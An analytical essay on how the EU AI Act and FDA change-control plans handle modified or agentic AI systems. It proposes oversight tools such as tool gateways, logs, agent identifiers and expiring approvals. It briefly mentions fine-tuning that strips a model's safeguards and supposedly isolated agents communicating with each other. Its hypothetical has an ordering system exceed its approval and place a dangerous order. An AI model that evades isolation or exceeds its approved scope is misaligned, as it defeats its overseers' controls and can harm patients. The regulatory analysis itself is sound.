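The EU makes whoever changes a system responsible for the result. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes over that role if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
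- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

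Under that exception, a hospital that ignored such a ban would have to show that the system met the Act's requirements, but might be unable to because this rule would give it no right to the records it needed. Schnurr points out that Article 25 separately requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help they will give. That duty has no matching exception, so it is unclear whether the original provider would still have to help.

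A gain in autonomy also does not by itself trigger new duties under Article 25. If a company lets a travel chatbot that is not high-risk book trips unattended, the chatbot probably remains not high-risk, so nobody takes on new duties. A law that favored passive systems would need its own triggers, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. EU guidance on product rules allows the provider to skip tests of anything the change did not affect.

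Schnurr, writing for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to decide promotions, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor supplied, because this changes no code but may change who gets interviews.

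Adding tools or a scaffold to a high-risk system can be a substantial change even if the model stays the same. Schnurr lists both as changes that may alter a system's risks, along with weaker filters and changes to human oversight.

The original provider can influence whether a later change counts as substantial by describing a wide range of future changes in its first assessment. A change described there is not substantial, and the Act makes a similar allowance for systems that continue to learn in use. This avoids repeated assessments, but it could undermine a favored category. A developer might get approval for a passive system while listing "connection to customers' ordering software" as a planned change. A regulator should therefore refuse to approve any plan that includes a version outside the category.

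Small updates can also add up. Suppose the rules allow any update that lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ten updates could take a system from 95% to just over 85% without breaking the rules. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider periodically checking whether minor updates have added up to a substantial change, though this would increase companies' costs. The check should compare the current version with the one the regulator approved, not with the previous version.

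A system's behavior can change even when nobody modifies it. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. An update that can be routine for the first program makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The pair becomes less safe, however, because the second program now receives scores unlike those in its own tests and may miss patients who are getting worse.

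Most general-purpose agents have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a changed agent with. An AI office assistant with access to a company's files might start ranking job applicants as part of a broader task, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr considers Article 25 a poor fit for purposes that emerge from a system's own behavior. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems could reduce this problem by treating many broadly advertised agents as high-risk from the start, which would provide an assessed version to compare later changes with. In May 2026 the European Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

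### The one-third guideline

A separate test applies to changes to general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

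If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also has to assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

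A third of the original training compute is a very high threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. Further training takes about the same number of operations per token, so a modifier would need more than 5.6 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. Training on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 50 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount, yet it may be enough to remove the model's safeguards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

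Adding a scaffold does not count toward this test's threshold. The guidelines generally define training compute as the computing that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters. For models with systemic risk they use a broader measure, but it still covers work to improve the model before deployment. A scaffold changes no parameters, so a customer who adds one to turn a chat model into an agent uses no training compute. Running the agent may take a lot of computing, but that is use rather than training. Lowering the threshold from a third to a thousandth would therefore make no difference.

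The test does not apply to the original provider either. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by that provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses. This is reasonable for the Act's purposes because the provider keeps its existing duties. But a favored category would need a different rule, since an update from the original provider could turn a weak model into a capable one.

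The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and says it may revise the guidelines as technology changes. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to updating the Act's main compute threshold for general-purpose models, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

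### Who has which duties

An agent built on another company's model involves at least two regulated objects, the model and the agent. Nannini and colleagues explain that the model's provider has duties for the model, while the agent's provider and deployer have separate duties for the agent. Suppose company A trains a general model, company B builds a recruitment agent on it, and a retailer uses the agent. If the retailer substantially modifies the agent, it replaces B as the provider of that version. A is still responsible for the model, and B for the unmodified agent it sells to other customers.

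This division works in principle, but each company sees only part of what happens. A doesn't know which tools B added, B may not know what the retailer changed, and the retailer can't examine the model's training. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make these information gaps worse, and that disclosure by providers is not enough to solve the problem of responsibility spread across many parties. A simple improvement would be to require anyone who adds a tool to an approved system to notify the system's provider and the regulator.

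Agents may also change their behavior gradually in use, for example by saving notes that affect later decisions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace these changes. Traceability would be a sensible minimum for a favored category too, because a developer that can't tell how its system has changed can't show that it still qualifies.

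### Approving changes in advance

The maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve a set of future changes along with the device, under the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The maker can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some other changes still require an application.

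A plan for a passive medical question-answering service might look like this:

- The provider may add newly published treatment guidelines if the service still answers at least 95% of a fixed set of 1,000 questions correctly.
- The provider may replace the model if the new version also stays below the legal limit on multistep tasks when testers wrap it.
- The provider must apply again before the service gets access to patient records or can write to any other system.

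The condition on replacing the model is easy to overlook. A newer model would probably answer medical questions better and so pass an accuracy test, but it might also be much better at acting as an agent.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for doing so. But the FDA's plans cover changes by manufacturers. They neither authorize nor prevent changes a hospital makes itself, so an approval also needs conditions that apply while the system is in use.

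### Conditions in the approval

An approval can list the tools a system may use and the addresses it may contact. Safin and Balta propose five levels of agency that offer a convenient scale for these limits: working only with supplied text, using local tools, having read-only access to outside sources, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are hard to undo. An approval for a passive system might allow nothing beyond read-only access. An action that is easy to undo can quickly become hard to undo. For example, a hospital can easily cancel a blood test until a nurse has drawn the blood.

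Software outside the model should enforce these limits. An instruction such as "do not place orders" works only if the model follows it, while a gateway that rejects every order works even if the model tries to place one. Read-only access can still leak data or trigger actions, because a request for a web page can include a patient's details in the address, and opening some links confirms a purchase. In August 2026 METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other, so a regulator should check that limits hold in use.

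The system can log each request, tool call and human approval, along with the model version running at the time. An inspector could then see that a service approved only to answer questions had sent 400 orders in a week. But a company can delete or alter its own logs, and a log of one scaffold shows nothing about another. The inspector could compare the company's logs with records kept by the receiving system, such as the hospital's ordering software.

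An agent identifier is a code that an agent attaches to its requests to show which system sent them, who is responsible for it and what that system is approved to do. Ordering software could then reject requests from a system approved only to answer questions. A cryptographic signature would make the code hard to forge. The check fails if the agent uses an employee's login, because its orders then look like the employee's. People who build unapproved agents also have no reason to identify them, unless the services they want to reach refuse unidentified software.

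The approval can require new tests after specified events, such as a new model, tool or group of users. A change of setting should also count. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a later version of an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine. It did much better than before at the company's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Frequent testing is expensive, and the results will always be out of date if a full test takes two weeks and the provider updates its model every week. It would be more practical to run a short automatic test after each update and a full test at longer intervals. A weakness is that a provider can decide a change was too minor to report.

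If approvals expire after a year, the provider has to show again that its system qualifies, and the regulator can catch some of the changes that nobody reported. A year may still be too long if models and scaffolds improve quickly. Ending an approval abruptly could be dangerous if a hospital depends on the service, so the regulator would need to allow time for a replacement.

None of these conditions is reliable once people can download the weights. Logs, identifiers and tool limits are in the surrounding software, which a user can replace. A license can require users to keep them, but enforcing it means finding the user first. When the approval expires, the provider can stop distributing the model, but existing copies will keep working.

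A regulator should treat the release of a model's weights as irreversible. It should base the model's legal category on how it performs after others have built software around it and trained it further. The regulator can still impose conditions on businesses that run the model, since they can be traced through their addresses and customers, but these conditions will not constrain someone who runs it privately.

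### A hospital adds ordering rights

Suppose a regulator approves a medical question-answering service as passive. Doctors type questions, and the service replies with text based on published treatment guidelines. The provider runs the model on its own computers. The approval prohibits connections to patient records or ordering software and requires notice of any new tool. One hospital then makes a series of changes.

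| Month | Change | Is the system still passive? |
|---|---|---|
| January | None | Yes |
| March | The hospital's software adds patients' records to the questions | Yes, but it breaches the approval |
| May | The software turns replies into draft orders, which a doctor signs | Arguably, if the doctor's review is real |
| July | The hospital drops the signature for "routine" orders | No |
| September | The provider installs a more capable model, as its change plan allows | No, and it now proposes several orders at a time |

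In October the system orders a potassium supplement for a patient with kidney failure, whose potassium is already dangerously high. It classifies the supplement as routine, so no doctor sees the order.

The system breached its approval in March, four months before it clearly stopped being passive. An inspector who checked its connections could therefore have acted early.

Under the EU AI Act, the hospital would probably be the provider of the ordering system. If the original service was high-risk, adding orders was an unforeseen change that affected its compliance. If the service was not high-risk, the hospital changed its purpose from looking up guidelines to treating individual patients. The changed system would then be high-risk if EU law required an outside body to assess it as a medical device. In either case, the hospital should have arranged a new conformity assessment before using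 the system. The one-third guideline is irrelevant because the hospital did not do any training.

The US approach to generative AI in medicine is less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on risk assessment and on monitoring devices after they reach the market. In response, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The hospital's changes increased both. In January a doctor could have caught a wrong answer, but in October a wrong order went straight to the pharmacy.

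The hospital should lose the lighter treatment for the system it built, since it added the ordering rights and removed the signature. It is harder to decide whether the provider should lose it too. A rule that always held the provider responsible would encourage it to block automated use, but would also penalize it for a decision the hospital concealed. A better rule would let the provider keep its category if it enforced the conditions and had no good reason to suspect a breach. Here the provider probably had reason to suspect one, because the hospital's requests contained patients' records and arrived in the same format every few seconds, including at three in the morning. The provider should have investigated and, if necessary, closed the account.

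The hospital's ordering software was the easiest place to prevent the harm. If the law had required that software to reject every medication order that lacked a clinician's signature, the potassium order would have failed, even if nobody had noticed that the question-answering service was no longer passive.
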